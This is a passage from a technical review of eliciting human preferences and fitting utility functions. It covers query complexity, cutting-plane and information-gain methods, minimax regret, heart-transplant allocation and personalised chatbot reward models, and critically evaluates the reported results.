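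If the gaps were swapped, the chance would be 0.14. Training therefore gives the faster choice the larger gap, and the imaginary comparison keeps both gaps positive. A comparison that is alone in its group contributes exactly as it would in a Bradley–Terry fit, so the method can also use answers without a recorded time.

With simulated response times, ResponseRank matched a Bradley–Terry model while using 61 to 83 per cent as much data. It also recovered the distances between utilities more accurately, which Kaufmann and colleagues could check because they had created the utilities.

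Real response times did not help when Kaufmann and colleagues tested them on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 people compared chatbot responses, with four people judging each pair. These people also had to grade the strength of their preferences, judge several qualities separately and explain their answers. The researchers suspect this extra work hid the relationship between response time and strength of preference. A simpler task might give better results, but for now the evidence for using response times with chatbot data comes from simulations.

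Ranking comparisons by how many of the four people agreed worked better. It raised the score on RewardBench 2, a test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry, and matched the Bradley–Terry result with about 30 per cent less data. Using people's own statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" added only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance.

But agreement does not measure strength of preference, since people may agree more about a spelling mistake than about a dangerous dose. The gain shows that agreement helps a reward model rank responses, perhaps partly by reducing the influence of doubtful labels. It does not show that the model has learned how much one improvement is worth compared with another.

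### How many numerical answers are enough

Numerical answers are slow to collect and open to bias, so it would help to need only a few. Amanatidis, Birmpas and colleagues (2019), in *Peeking Behind the Ordinal Curtain*, study how much a few such answers reduce distortion in elections. They assume that we already have every voter's full ranking of the m options and can ask voters what particular options are worth to them.

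A simple method is to ask each voter for the values of their top few options and pick the option with the highest total, counting every unknown value as zero. With λ questions per voter, the distortion is at most 1 + (m − 1) / λ.

Their better method uses the ranking to reduce the number of questions. Each voter gives the value of their favourite option, and the method then searches down their ranking for the last option worth at least about half as much. Because the options are in order, each question can halve the list, so the search takes about log₂ m questions. The method repeats the search for a quarter, an eighth and so on, down to about 2/m of the favourite's value. For each voter, it credits each option with the highest of these levels that the option reaches, or zero if it reaches none. It then picks the option with the highest total across voters.

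The credits are too low by a factor of less than 2, so the credited part of the best option's value is less than twice the winner's total. The method also ignores some small values, each less than 2/m of the voter's value for their favourite. All voters' values for their favourites add up to at most m times the winner's total, so the ignored part is also less than twice that total. The distortion is therefore below 4 however many options there are.

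Each voter goes through about log₂ m searches of about log₂ m questions each, so the number of questions per voter grows with the square of log m. The table shows what the two methods guarantee with the same number of questions.

| Options | Questions per voter | Distortion limit, repeated search | Distortion limit, top values only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 3.6 | 3.0 |
| 1,000 | 101 | 3.7 | 10.9 |
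| 10,000 | 197 | 3.7 | 51.8 |

With 100 options, asking for the top 50 values is simpler and gives a better guarantee. The search becomes worthwhile only with longer lists, and even then it needs more answers than most people would be willing to give.

If voters' answers are only accurate to within a constant factor, the limit is higher but still doesn't grow with m. Voters can also answer questions such as "is A at least twice as good as B?" instead of giving numbers. The number of questions still grows with the squared logarithm of m, but the proof then requires each voter's values to add up to 1, because we can't tell from ratios alone whether one voter cares more than another.

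Zhao and colleagues apply this result to AI training, with user queries as the voters and the model's strategies as the options. In their version of the theorem, the number of numerical answers is proportional to the squared logarithm of the number of strategies, but they don't mention that this is the number for each query. With 100 strategies, the method could need 50 answers about every query. The original theorem also chooses a single option for all voters, whereas a language model can use different strategies for different queries. Zhao and colleagues say that designing and calibrating these numerical questions in practice is still an open problem.

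*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021) reports a conjecture by Amanatidis and colleagues that fewer questions, only about log m per voter for m options, are enough to keep the distortion of an election constant. But they prove that no fixed number of questions per voter can do this as the number of options grows, if voters' values are unrestricted. For the related problem of matching n people to n items, *Every Bit Helps*, by Ebadian and Shah, cites and extends a later result in which two questions per person limit the distortion to a multiple of √n.

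### One graded answer from each person

These limits allow for any utilities that fit the rankings, but much less information is enough if utilities have a known structure. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a list of numbers describes each chatbot response and that a person's utility is a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights differ between people, but the squares of each person's weights add up to 1.

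Under these assumptions, asking each of a very large number of people for one plain comparison is enough to find the response with the highest average utility. The questioner chooses pairs of responses that differ in every possible direction, and records the direction of the difference whenever someone prefers the first response. For any one person, the average of the recorded directions is proportional to their weights. Averaging over everyone therefore gives the average weights, which determine the average utility of every response.

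One plain comparison per person can't show how much people disagree. Suppose half of a population likes formal responses and the other half dislikes them just as much, while another population is divided in the same way about long responses. Every plain comparison splits both populations about evenly, so we can't tell them apart. If we instead ask each person whether they strongly prefer a formal response to an informal one of the same length, half of the first population will say yes, and almost nobody in the second will.

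Ge and colleagues prove that this works in general. If "strongly" means that the difference in utility exceeds a threshold, one such answer per person identifies the whole distribution of weights, for almost every threshold. Two plain comparisons per person would also identify it. A developer could then avoid a response that most people like slightly but a minority hates, a split that the average utility alone might not reveal.

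The result requires "strongly" to mean the same size of difference for everyone. It also requires the lists of numbers to reflect how much each prompt matters, which plain comparisons between answers to the same prompt can't determine. Ge and colleagues assume the right numbers are given. In practice, a developer would get them from a language model, and nothing ensures that those numbers would give enough weight to a dangerous dose.

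## How many comparisons are needed and how to choose them

The number of questions a person has to answer depends on whether we want to predict their next answer, recover their utility function, or make one good decision for them. In the umbrella example, two or three comparisons between sure outcomes give the ranking, from which we can predict every later comparison of that kind. To recover u, we have to ask about lotteries, and each further decimal place takes three or four more questions. To decide about a single walk, we need to ask only whether u is greater than 1 minus the chance of rain.

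### Sorting a list

Suppose someone ranks n unrelated outcomes with no ties and no mistakes. There are n! possible orders, where n! means n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Each comparison has two possible answers, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2^k orders. A method that always finds the right order therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case.

We can get close to this limit by inserting outcomes into a sorted list one at a time. We compare each new outcome with the middle one in the list, then with the middle one in whichever half it belongs to, and so on until only one place is left.

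| Outcomes | Lower limit | Insertion, at most | Every pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 22 | 25 | 45 |
| 100 | 525 | 573 | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 8,530 | 8,977 | 499,500 |

The common rule of thumb of n log n comparisons is far too low for 1,000 outcomes if the logarithm is to base 10. It gives 3,000 comparisons, which can distinguish about 10^903 orders, but 1,000 outcomes have more than 10^2567 possible orders. At four seconds an answer, sorting by binary insertion would take about ten hours, compared with 555 hours for comparing every pair.

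Insertion is sensitive to mistakes, though. Placing an outcome in a list of nearly 1,000 takes up to ten answers, and an early mistake puts it in the wrong half of the list, which later answers can't correct. If each answer is right 95 per cent of the time, all ten are right only about 60 per cent of the time.

Finding the best of 1,000 sure outcomes takes 999 comparisons, because every other outcome has to lose once. Finding both the best and the worst takes 1,498. Instead of sorting, we could then ask seven lottery questions about each of the other 998 outcomes, which would narrow each utility to a range 1/128 wide. This would take 8,484 answers in total, slightly fewer than a complete sort. The answers would show strength of preference as well as most of the order, but lottery questions are harder to answer, and the certainty effect distorts the responses.

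### Why random pairs need more answers

If two outcomes are next to each other in the ranking, every other outcome is either above both or below both, so we can learn their order only by comparing them directly. Any method that finds the full ranking of n outcomes therefore has to compare all n − 1 neighbouring pairs. Insertion leads us to these pairs, but a randomly drawn pair is rarely one of them. With 1,000 outcomes, only 2 per cent of pairs are within ten places of each other. If we went through all 499,500 pairs in random order, we would reach the last neighbouring pair after about 499,000 comparisons on average.

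Random draws that can repeat a pair need even more comparisons, a number that grows in proportion to n² log n. Mohsin, Umer and Fox (2026) give this figure in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* for ranking a language model's candidate solutions to a maths problem. They conclude that for eight candidates, numerical scores are about 24 times as efficient as comparisons. But eight candidates have only 28 pairs, and choosing the pairs by insertion would take at most 17 comparisons if the answers are consistent, or about two comparisons for each numerical score.

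### Counting weights instead of orders

We need far fewer answers if utility is a weighted sum of features. Each pair of outcomes divides the possible weights into those that give the higher utility to one outcome and those that give it to the other. With six features whose weights add up to 1, five of the weights are free, so each of the 499,500 pairs of 1,000 outcomes makes a cut through a five-dimensional space. These cuts create at most about 2^88 regions, each with its own order of the outcomes. The same counting argument therefore gives a minimum of no more than 88 answers, compared with 8,530 for unrelated outcomes.

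If we want the weights themselves, the number of answers depends on how precise they have to be. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, prove a lower limit for d features when the estimated weights must give every outcome a utility within ε of the true one. Their proof also works by counting:

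- Choose as many sets of weights as possible so that any two of them disagree by more than 2ε about the utility of some outcome. Since d − 1 weights are free, there is room for at least c × (1/ε)^(d − 1) sets, where c doesn't depend on ε.
- Each question has three possible answers, because the person may also say that the outcomes are equally good. Q questions therefore have at most 3^Q patterns of answers.
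- If there are fewer patterns than sets of weights, two of the sets lead to the same pattern, and the method returns the same estimate for both. That estimate can't be within ε of both sets, because they are more than 2ε apart.

So 3^Q must be at least c × (1/ε)^(d − 1), which means Q grows at least in proportion to d × log(1/ε). With six features, halving the error raises the minimum by only about three questions. This assumes answers contain no mistakes. Halving the standard error of a Bradley–Terry fit, which allows for mistakes, takes four times as many answers.

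### Good predictions without the right weights

Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, compare two ways of collecting answers when utility is a weighted sum of m features with non-negative weights. In passive learning, the pairs come at random from an unknown source, while in active learning the researcher chooses each pair.

If people make no mistakes, random pairs are enough to predict new answers. The number of answers needed is at most proportional to

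(m + log(1/δ)) / ε

where ε is the share of new answers that we are willing to predict wrongly, and δ is the chance of missing that target. Here, the new pairs have to come from the same source as the old ones. A type of pair that has hardly ever appeared can then cause few errors, because it will hardly ever appear in future.

Answers that we can predict perfectly may reveal nothing about the weights. Suppose we always show someone two flats, one of which is cheaper, larger and better located than the other. Everyone prefers the better flat, whatever their weights, so we can predict every answer. But however many answers we collect, we can't tell a person who cares only about rent from one who cares only about size. If either person later has to choose between a cheap small flat and an expensive large one, these answers won't help us predict their choice.

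Both results change when people make mistakes in their answers. Ge and colleagues prove that no method can efficiently predict a person's true preferences for every possible source of pairs if answers become close to coin tosses when utilities are nearly equal, as they do under the Bradley–Terry and Thurstone models. Their proof uses a source that always shows the same near-tie. If the utility gap is 0.01 under the Bradley–Terry model, the better option wins 50.25 per cent of the time, and we would need about 160,000 answers for its lead to reach two standard errors. This is a serious obstacle to prediction, but it hardly matters for a decision between those two options, since the wrong choice would lose only 0.01 in utility. Ge and colleagues also show that prediction is efficient again for sources that spread pairs widely and evenly enough.

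Mistakes can also make the weights easier to recover. Under the Bradley–Terry model, how often people choose one option over another shows how large the utility gap between them is, so random pairs can identify the weights if they vary enough in every direction. As before, this requires knowing the curve that links gaps to choice rates.

A researcher who chooses the pairs can recover the weights without that help. If the person answers without mistakes, the method of Ge and colleagues runs a binary search on each free weight in turn. It constructs two outcomes that would be equally good if the weight were in the middle of its remaining range, and the person's preference shows which half to keep. The number of questions is proportional to m × log(√m/ε), which is close to the lower limit.

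To handle noisy answers, the method repeats each question many times and follows the majority. If the answers are almost evenly split, the true weights must be close to the dividing line, so the search on that weight can stop. The number of answers needed is efficient in theory but not in practice. With six features, an error of at most 0.05, 95 per cent confidence and choices that follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 5, the formula requires more than 30,000 repeats of each question. Fewer repeats would often be enough, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

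The method also requires outcomes with whatever features the search selects. These are easy to produce for flats described on paper, but someone would have to write a chatbot answer with exactly those features, and it might look strange to the person judging it.

### When utility has no simple form

These results depend heavily on the assumption that utility is a weighted sum. Zilberstein and colleagues assume only that an improvement in one feature never makes an outcome worse. In their example, two people each regard every outcome as either good or bad, any gain in one feature comes with a loss in another, and we want the outcome with the highest total utility. They prove that the amount of information we have to collect can grow exponentially with the number of features.

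The proof uses outcomes that are strong on exactly half of the features and lack the others. None of these outcomes is at least as good as another on every feature, so knowing that someone likes one doesn't help predict whether they like any other. With 20 features, there are 184,756 such outcomes. Finding one that both people like is the same problem as finding an entry common to two arbitrary lists, and computer scientists had already proved that this problem has no shortcut.

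Learning a single person's preferences can also take many comparisons. Suppose they like one of the 184,756 outcomes and think the rest are equally bad. Each comparison tests two outcomes, so we might need about 92,000 comparisons to find the one they like.

Few people have preferences this arbitrary, and the theorem is about finding the exact best outcome in the worst case. Still, it shows that no method can guarantee to learn preferences in general from few answers without assuming something about their form. A weighted sum is one such assumption, but the theorem gives no evidence that it is the right one.

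### Cutting planes

If utility is a weighted sum, each answer rules out part of the space of possible weights. Cutting-plane methods choose questions that divide the remaining space near its middle. Zilberstein and colleagues use this version:

1. Start with every set of weights that are not negative and add up to 1.
2. Find the analytic centre of the remaining weights, a point that keeps well away from all the edges.
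3. Construct two outcomes that would be equally good if the centre were the true weights, and ask which one the person prefers.
4. Discard the weights that disagree with the answer.
5. Repeat until the remaining weights are close together.

Suppose a person is choosing a flat by rent, size and location. The first centre gives each feature a weight of 1/3. We could ask the person to compare a flat that scores 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5 with one that scores 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5, which have the same total under these weights. If the person prefers the first flat, rent matters more to them than size, and we can discard half of the possible weights.

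In many pairs, the two outcomes would be equally good if the weights were at the centre. Of these, the algorithm picks a pair whose outcomes differ along the direction in which it estimates the weights are most uncertain. To allow for mistaken answers, it can also keep weights that disagree with an answer by only a small margin.

After any number of questions, we can measure the remaining space to see how wrong the estimate could be, but we can't predict how many questions we will need. The space may become long and thin, and Zilberstein and colleagues report that the method can stall when they ask for high precision.

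### Expected information gain

Cutting planes treat weights as either possible or impossible. We can instead start with a probability distribution over the weights and ask whichever question we expect to reduce our uncertainty most. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, so that a fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 and a certain result has an entropy of 0. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Asking Smarter Questions*, apply this approach to robots:

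1. Draw many sets of weights from the current distribution.
2. For each possible question, calculate how likely each answer would be under each set of weights.
3. Take the entropy of the average answer and subtract the average entropy of the answer under each set. The result is the expected information gain.
4. Ask the question with the largest gain, update the distribution and repeat.

The subtraction matters because an answer can be unpredictable for two reasons. We may not know the person's weights, in which case we learn about them from the answer. Or the person may find the options equally good, in which case the answer is random and we learn little.

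For example, suppose someone's u is equally likely to be 0.9, like Ruth's, or 0.2, like Jim's, and that their choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 5. We offer them a choice between the middle outcome and a lottery with a 50 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 50 per cent chance of the worst. Ruth would take the middle outcome 88 per cent of the time and Jim 18 per cent. The average is 53 per cent, which has an entropy of 0.997 bits. The entropies for Ruth and Jim are 0.527 and 0.685 bits, which average 0.606, so the question's information gain is 0.997 − 0.606 = 0.39 bits. If we raised the lottery's chance of the best outcome to 95 per cent, the gain would fall to 0.21 bits.

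These calculations depend on an accurate starting distribution. Merker and colleagues consider a robot that has already watched a person demonstrate a task, such as carrying a cup of coffee past a laptop. The person may have paid attention to the laptop and forgotten about the distance to other people. If the starting distribution is based on the assumption that the whole demonstration was deliberate, it will give too much certainty to the weight on that distance, and the robot's first questions will go towards correcting the error.

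They therefore correct the distribution before asking any questions. The corrected distribution stays concentrated for features that the person demonstrated well and becomes flat for those they neglected. It also pulls the weights of irrelevant features towards zero, because the demonstrations can suggest a preference about them by coincidence. In simulations of two tasks, this improved the quality of the robot's preferred movements by an average of 13.0 per cent after five questions and 11.3 per cent after ten, compared with standard information gain.

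In a study with 12 people, the corrected distribution and a note telling people which feature to focus on each improved results after ten questions per task, and worked best together. But the researchers told the robot which features the demonstrations had neglected, which it would normally have to infer. The note also has a drawback in longer sessions, because answers based only on distance from the cup don't show how people weigh that distance against the safety of the laptop. In the simulations with one neglected feature, results with such notes peaked early and then declined.

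### Questions aimed at one decision

In the earlier choice between the middle outcome for certain and a gamble that gives the best outcome with a 30 per cent chance and otherwise the worst, we only need to know whether u is above 0.3. Under the uniform prior, the middle outcome is the better choice for now, with an expected loss of 0.045.

The value of information measures how much a question would improve the decision. Urszula Chajewska, Daphne Koller and Ronald Parr proposed choosing questions about utility in this way in 2000. The basic procedure is:

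1. For each possible answer to a question, find the option that would then have the highest expected utility.
2. Average these expected utilities, weighting each by the probability of the answer.
3. Subtract the expected utility of the option that looks best now.
4. Ask the question with the largest improvement, or stop if no improvement is worth the trouble of asking.

We can compare this with information gain by asking whether the person prefers the middle outcome to a chance q of the best one. The table assumes they answer without mistakes.

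| q | Information about u, in bits | Improvement in expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.61 | 0.034 |
| 0.3 | 0.88 | 0.045 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.025 |
| 0.7 | 0.88 | 0 |

The question with q = 0.5 gives the most information, but the one with q = 0.3 is best for the decision because it removes all of the expected loss. The question with q = 0.7 gives as much information as the one with q = 0.3 but doesn't help with this decision, because the person should take the middle outcome whether u is above or below 0.7. Even if u is below 0.7, its average is 0.35, which is high enough to justify that choice.

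As with the standard gamble, the best question for a single decision is which option the person prefers. The method is more useful when there are many options or the person can't easily judge them directly.

Looking only one question ahead can make us stop too early. Suppose we think there is a 90 per cent chance that u is 0.9 and a 10 per cent chance that it is 0.2, and that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with β = 5. No single answer comparing the middle outcome with a lottery would make us give up the middle outcome, so every question has a value of zero when we look one question ahead. But three answers in favour of a 50 per cent lottery would change our decision. A better procedure would consider sequences of questions, but the number of possible sequences grows very quickly.

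Minimax regret does not require a probability distribution. Craig Boutilier and colleagues developed it for auctions and other decisions in which the utility function is only partly known. An option's maximum regret is the most utility we could lose by choosing it, under any utility function that fits the answers so far.

1. Calculate the maximum regret of each option.
2. Provisionally choose the option with the smallest maximum regret.
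3. If that regret is acceptable, stop.
4. Otherwise, ask a question that could rule out the utilities responsible for the regret, and repeat.

At the start, the middle outcome has a maximum regret of 0.3, which occurs if u is 0, and the 30 per cent lottery has a maximum regret of 0.7, so we provisionally choose the middle outcome. Suppose the person then tells us they prefer a 50 per cent lottery to the middle outcome, so u is below 0.5. The maximum regret is still 0.3 for the middle outcome but only 0.2 for the 30 per cent lottery, so we switch. If the next answer shows that u is above 0.25, the middle outcome's maximum regret falls to 0.05 and we switch back. We might well stop there, without knowing which option is better.

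Halving the range of u in this way would take two questions on average to settle the choice. Asking about a 30 per cent lottery settles it in one. But if we learn only that u is above 0.3, we still don't know whether this person should take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 50 per cent.

Zilberstein and colleagues raise the same objection to using minimax regret. They want utilities they can reuse when the available options change, and small regret over one set of options doesn't guarantee small regret over another. They also show when the aims of small regret and accurate utilities coincide. If the available outcomes include every mix of features on a sphere, and we scale the weights to length 1, then choosing by estimated weights at a distance e from the true ones loses exactly e²/2 in utility. Roughly correct weights are therefore good enough for decisions of this kind. An error of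 0.05 in the weights, for example, reduces utility by only 0.00125, where the best outcome has a utility of 1.

### A two-phase algorithm

Zilberstein and colleagues recommend starting with up to 30 cutting-plane questions, which usually narrow the weights quickly. If the result isn't precise enough, the method switches to sieving, a procedure with a guaranteed limit on the expected number of questions.

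Sieving starts with a long list of hypothetical outcomes that covers the sphere closely. For a person with a given set of weights, the best outcome on the sphere has its features in the same proportions as those weights. To find the weights, we can therefore look for the person's favourite outcome:

1. Draw a small random sample from the list and add the best outcome found so far.
2. Ask the person enough comparisons to sort the sample.
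3. Discard every outcome on the list that cannot beat the new favourite, judging by the sorted sample and the answers from the first phase.
4. Repeat until the list is short, then compare the remaining outcomes directly.

The third step avoids most of the questions. Suppose a person prefers a flat scoring 5 for rent and 3 for size to one scoring 4 for rent and 5 for size. They will give up two points for size to gain one for rent. If utility is a weighted sum, they will also give up four to gain two, so we can discard a flat scoring 3 for rent and 7 for size without asking about it. On average, each round of sieving removes at least half of the list.

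The guaranteed limit grows in proportion to

d² × log²(1/ε) × log(d × log(1/ε))

which is well above the lower limit of d × log(1/ε). In simulations with six features, though, the two-phase method did much better than sieving alone. Zilberstein and colleagues gave each method the same 20 random sets of weights at each level of precision, with at most 250 questions.

| Method | Questions when answers have no mistakes |
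|---|---|
| Random pairs | Didn't reach the target within 250 |
| Sieving alone | More than 100 at high precision |
| Cutting planes alone | Up to about 50 |
| Two phases | Fewer than cutting planes, sieving or minimax regret |
| Binary search by Ge and colleagues | About the same as two phases |

They then added noise by having the simulated person judge the difference in utility with an error of up to δ in either direction. Each method had a target error of 0.05 in the weights. The noise affected the binary search most, and the two-phase method had 30 per cent less error. This is a good reason to prefer the two-phase method for human answers, although cutting planes alone also performed well.

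The cutting-plane and two-phase methods were only relatively robust to noise. When δ was 0.1, their errors stayed below 0.35, which is up to seven times the target. The noise was also fairly mild, because a simulated person never made a mistake when the utilities differed by more than δ, whereas real people sometimes misread an easy question. Every simulated person's utility function was exactly a weighted sum, so the simulations can't show what happens when it isn't. In a study with 26 people, the method asked an average of about 40 questions.

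Inferences from a sorted sample can also magnify mistakes. In the example with flats, we doubled a trade-off the person had accepted. If they had misjudged it by δ, our conclusion could be wrong by 2δ. Zilberstein and colleagues suggest limiting how far an inference can multiply earlier answers, but each round may then discard fewer outcomes, so their upper bound on the number of questions is no longer guaranteed to hold.

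### Whether to reduce uncertainty everywhere

Many methods for choosing which chatbot responses to compare try to reduce uncertainty about the whole utility function, often using ideas from the statistical theory of experimental design. A D-optimal design minimizes the volume of the range of plausible weights, and a G-optimal design reduces the largest uncertainty about any one pair. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that neither is the right aim for predicting which response people prefer.

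Suppose we estimate the utility gap between two responses as 3, give or take 2, for one pair and 0.2, give or take 0.5, for another. We should ask about the second pair, because its range includes zero and we don't yet know which response is better. The first pair's range is entirely above zero, so we already know which response is better there. A G-optimal design would still concentrate on the first pair, because its estimate is less precise.

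Zhao and Jun therefore divide the uncertainty about each gap by the size of the gap, and choose comparisons to reduce the largest of these ratios. In this example, the ratios are 0.67 and 2.5. The best choice of comparisons depends on the true gaps, which are unknown at the start, so an algorithm has to estimate them as the answers arrive. For the Bradley–Terry model with gaps of limited size, Zhao and Jun prove that the main term in the number of answers their algorithm uses is within a constant factor of a lower bound on the number needed. They also report that their methods needed fewer answers than existing ones on real and artificial data.

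This optimality applies to predicting the preferred response correctly in every pair on a fixed list. The number of answers needed grows without limit as the smallest utility gap within a pair approaches zero, and the theory excludes exact ties. A developer who only wants to give users good responses may need to ask few questions about near-ties, since choosing the slightly worse response loses almost no utility.

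A similar objection applies to expected information gain about the weights, because a question can make the weights more certain without changing any prediction or decision. Merker and colleagues do not claim that this criterion is optimal. It makes most sense when a researcher doesn't yet know which decisions the utilities will be used for, and so can't tell which uncertainties will matter.

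## How accurate utilities fitted from few human answers are

The limits on the number of questions rely on assumptions about how people answer and what form their utilities take. To see how well a fitted utility function describes a real person, we have to compare its predictions with answers not used to fit it. Zilberstein and colleagues did this in a study of how the United States should allocate donor hearts.

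### Forty questions about heart transplants

Each question compared the results of two allocation systems on six measures: years of life gained per donor heart, survival on the waiting list, the share of patients who receive a transplant within a year, transplant rates for two disadvantaged groups, and the distance each heart travels. In one question, option B gained 0.7 more years of life per donor and avoided 692 deaths a year on the waiting list, but it meant 95 fewer transplants a year, and 55 fewer for patients from poor areas. People could choose A, B or "too close to call".

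The 26 participants came from academic communities and each answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. The researchers excluded people who gave up, typically after about eight questions. Each participant then answered ten new, randomly chosen questions, and the fitted utilities predicted 75.8 per cent of these answers correctly. A weighted sum almost never predicts an exact tie, so the 12 answers of "too close to call" usually counted as errors. Without those answers, the accuracy was 80.0 per cent.

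With 26 people, the standard error of that average is about 3 percentage points. Each participant's score is a much less precise measure. If someone's fitted utilities would correctly predict 80 per cent of their answers in the long run, the utilities would still have a 12 per cent chance of mispredicting at least four answers out of ten.

Half of the participants also explained their choices in their own words. Zilberstein and colleagues gave three language models these explanations and each person's earlier answers, and asked them to predict the test answers. The best model was right 73.1 per cent of the time, or 79.2 per cent when it also received the fitted weights. The fitted utilities alone were right 82.3 per cent of the time. That is only four more correct answers out of 130, too few to conclude that the fitted utilities are better. But even with the explanations, no language model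 predicted more accurately than the fitted utilities.

This comparison leaves out a simpler method, predicting everyone's answers from the average participant's weights. On average, people gave a weight of 0.37 to years of life gained, 0.28 to survival on the waiting list and at most 0.12 to each of the other four measures. We might be able to predict many people's answers from those averages without asking them anything. We therefore can't tell from an accuracy of 80 per cent how much each person's 40 answers improved the predictions.

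### Scoring a policy with the utility it maximises

Zilberstein and colleagues averaged the participants' weights and trained an allocation policy to maximise the resulting utility. They tested it in a simulation based on real patient data from April to December 2019. The policy achieved 95 per cent of the utility of the best allocation possible with hindsight, while the current US policy achieved 66 per cent.

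Both percentages are calculated from the elicited weights, so they can't be used to check whether the weights are right. Suppose we estimate Jim's u as 0.62 when it is really 0.2, and the chance of rain is 50 per cent. We advise him to take the umbrella, and this advice scores 100 per cent because it is the best choice under our estimate. But under his real utilities, taking the umbrella is worth 0.2 and leaving it is worth 0.5, so the advice should score 40 per cent.

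The new policy's advantage over the current one hardly depends on the exact weights. The new policy raised the years of life gained per donor from 4.5 to 10.1 and did at least slightly better on four of the other five measures. It did worse on distance, which rose from 610 to 731 miles per heart, so only someone who cared a great deal about distance would prefer the current policy.

Accurate weights matter more in the comparison with a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient with the highest predicted gain in years of life. This rule achieved 92 per cent of the best possible utility. The new policy gained slightly fewer years of life per donor than the rule (10.10 against 10.21) but gave transplants to more of the patients from poor areas (66.2 per cent against 60.8 per cent). Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the weights, and the test does not check whether they are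 accurate.

### Choosing a response after ten questions

Another way to test a fitted utility is to use it to choose something and ask the person whether they like the result. *Inference-Time Personalized Alignment with a Few User Preference Queries* (Pădurean, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2025) did this with a choice between 20 answers to a question about food or 40 images for a design request. Its method, UserAlign, assumes utility is a weighted sum of features computed by another AI model. It repeatedly asks for a comparison between the current favourite and the response that might beat it by the most, and discards any weights that contradict the reply.

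The researchers recruited 960 people on Mechanical Turk. Some used their own preferences, and others played a character from a short description. At the end, each person compared the chosen response with the AI model's default response. The table shows how often they preferred the chosen response.

| Task | Comparisons | Response picked at random | Fit to random pairs | UserAlign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
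| Food, own preferences | 5 | 43.8% | 73.3% | 79.2% |
| Food, own preferences | 10 | 43.8% | 76.7% | 85.8% |
| Images, own preferences | 10 | 42.3% | 78.3% | 79.8% |
| Images, own preferences | 20 | 42.3% | 79.2% | 82.4% |
| Food, playing a character | 10 | 44.2% | 78.3% | 89.2% |
| Images, playing a character | 20 | 46.9% | 81.5% | 90.0% |

Even five comparisons helped a lot. The evidence that UserAlign chooses better questions than random selection does is weaker when people use their own preferences. After ten questions about food, it leads by 9 points, with a standard error of about 5, and its lead for images could easily be due to chance. UserAlign also repeatedly shows people the option it ranks highest, so familiarity may explain part of its success.

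Each image is represented by 512 numbers, and 20 answers can't determine a weight for each one. UserAlign could still find a good image because it only had to choose among 40. Its success is evidence that a few answers can be enough for one decision, but not that the fitted weights describe the person's preferences.

### Simulated users and reassuring intervals

In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) use a person's choices to build a customised language model. Their method, Bayesian Pairwise Merging, starts with a library of models, each trained on one criterion, such as brevity or vivid imagery. It estimates how much weight the person gives each criterion, then averages the models' parameters using those weights.

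In the main tests, language models played the users, such as an emergency doctor or a children's librarian. After 100 answers from each simulated user, the customised model beat an equal-weight mixture in 91.7 per cent of decided comparisons for summaries of radiology reports, 77.1 per cent for image captions and 64.3 per cent for stories. The same language model, given the same description of the user, both supplied the answers and judged the results. These figures therefore measure how well the method follows a simulated user's choices, and a simulated user may be much more consistent than a person.

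The only participant in the human test was an author of the paper, who was instructed to judge captions as an editor of children's picture books for 100 comparisons and then as a magazine editor for 89. In each role, the author then preferred captions from the model fitted to that role over captions from the other model in about 95 per cent of decided cases. The author didn't know which model had written which caption, but did know the hypothesis. The test shows that the method can respond to human choices between two very different styles, but not how well it would learn an ordinary user's preferences.

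Shen and colleagues also calculated 90 per cent intervals for the weights divided by a measure of the noise in the user's choices. Well-calibrated intervals would contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. In simulations, these intervals did so 88.9 per cent of the time after 10 comparisons and 89.2 per cent after 25.

The researchers had drawn the simulated users' weights from the method's own prior, so this result does not show precise learning from very few answers. Intervals based on the prior alone contained the true value 89.8 and 89.9 per cent of the time, and were slightly narrower on average. Good coverage shows that the method reported its uncertainty accurately under these conditions, but the narrower prior intervals suggest that 10 or 25 answers had barely reduced that uncertainty.

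The results were worse when the prior was wrong. When Shen and colleagues doubled the setting that controls how strongly the prior favours equal weights, coverage of the weights fell to between 70.6 and 77.1 per cent. They also simulated users who gave a weight of 0.3 to each of three criteria and divided the remaining 0.1 among the rest. For stories, which had 16 criteria, coverage was between 81.1 and 81.4 per cent. That is almost exactly 13/16, so the intervals may have contained all 13 small weights and missed all three large ones, which belong to the criteria the user cares about most.

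### Other people's answers as a prior

Shen and colleagues chose a prior that treats every criterion alike. Another option is to learn the prior from other people. Suppose that u varies between people with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2, and that twenty answers from one person give an estimate with a standard error of 0.23, as in the earlier fit. If both distributions are bell curves, the best estimate is a compromise between the person's own result and the average:

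estimate = k × own result + (1 − k) × 0.5, where k = 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.23²) = 0.43

The typical error across the population then falls from 0.23 to 0.15. But the prior pulls every estimate towards the average, so it helps unusual people less and can make their estimates worse. Jim's typical error falls only from 0.23 to 0.20, and Ruth's rises to 0.25. Her estimate averages about 0.67, though her u is 0.9. If the chance of rain is 30 per cent, an adviser using 0.67 would tell her to leave the umbrella, which would lower her expected utility by 0.2.

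In *One Adapts to Any*, Cai, Li and colleagues (2026) propose Meta Reward Modeling, which learns a prior of this kind indirectly. The method represents each person's preferences as a weighted sum of two shared reward functions. It uses other people's data to look for starting weights from which one small adjustment, based on a few of a person's answers, will predict their other answers well. Cai and colleagues tested it on real people's judgements from PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations, and from a set of summaries of Reddit posts.

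Starting each person's weights from a learned, shared point improved accuracy. On PRISM, the method predicted 64.9 per cent of new people's choices, compared with 64.2 per cent for a single Bradley–Terry model that treated everyone alike. Without the shared start, fitting each person separately from about three conversations gave 63.1 per cent, which was worse than the single model.
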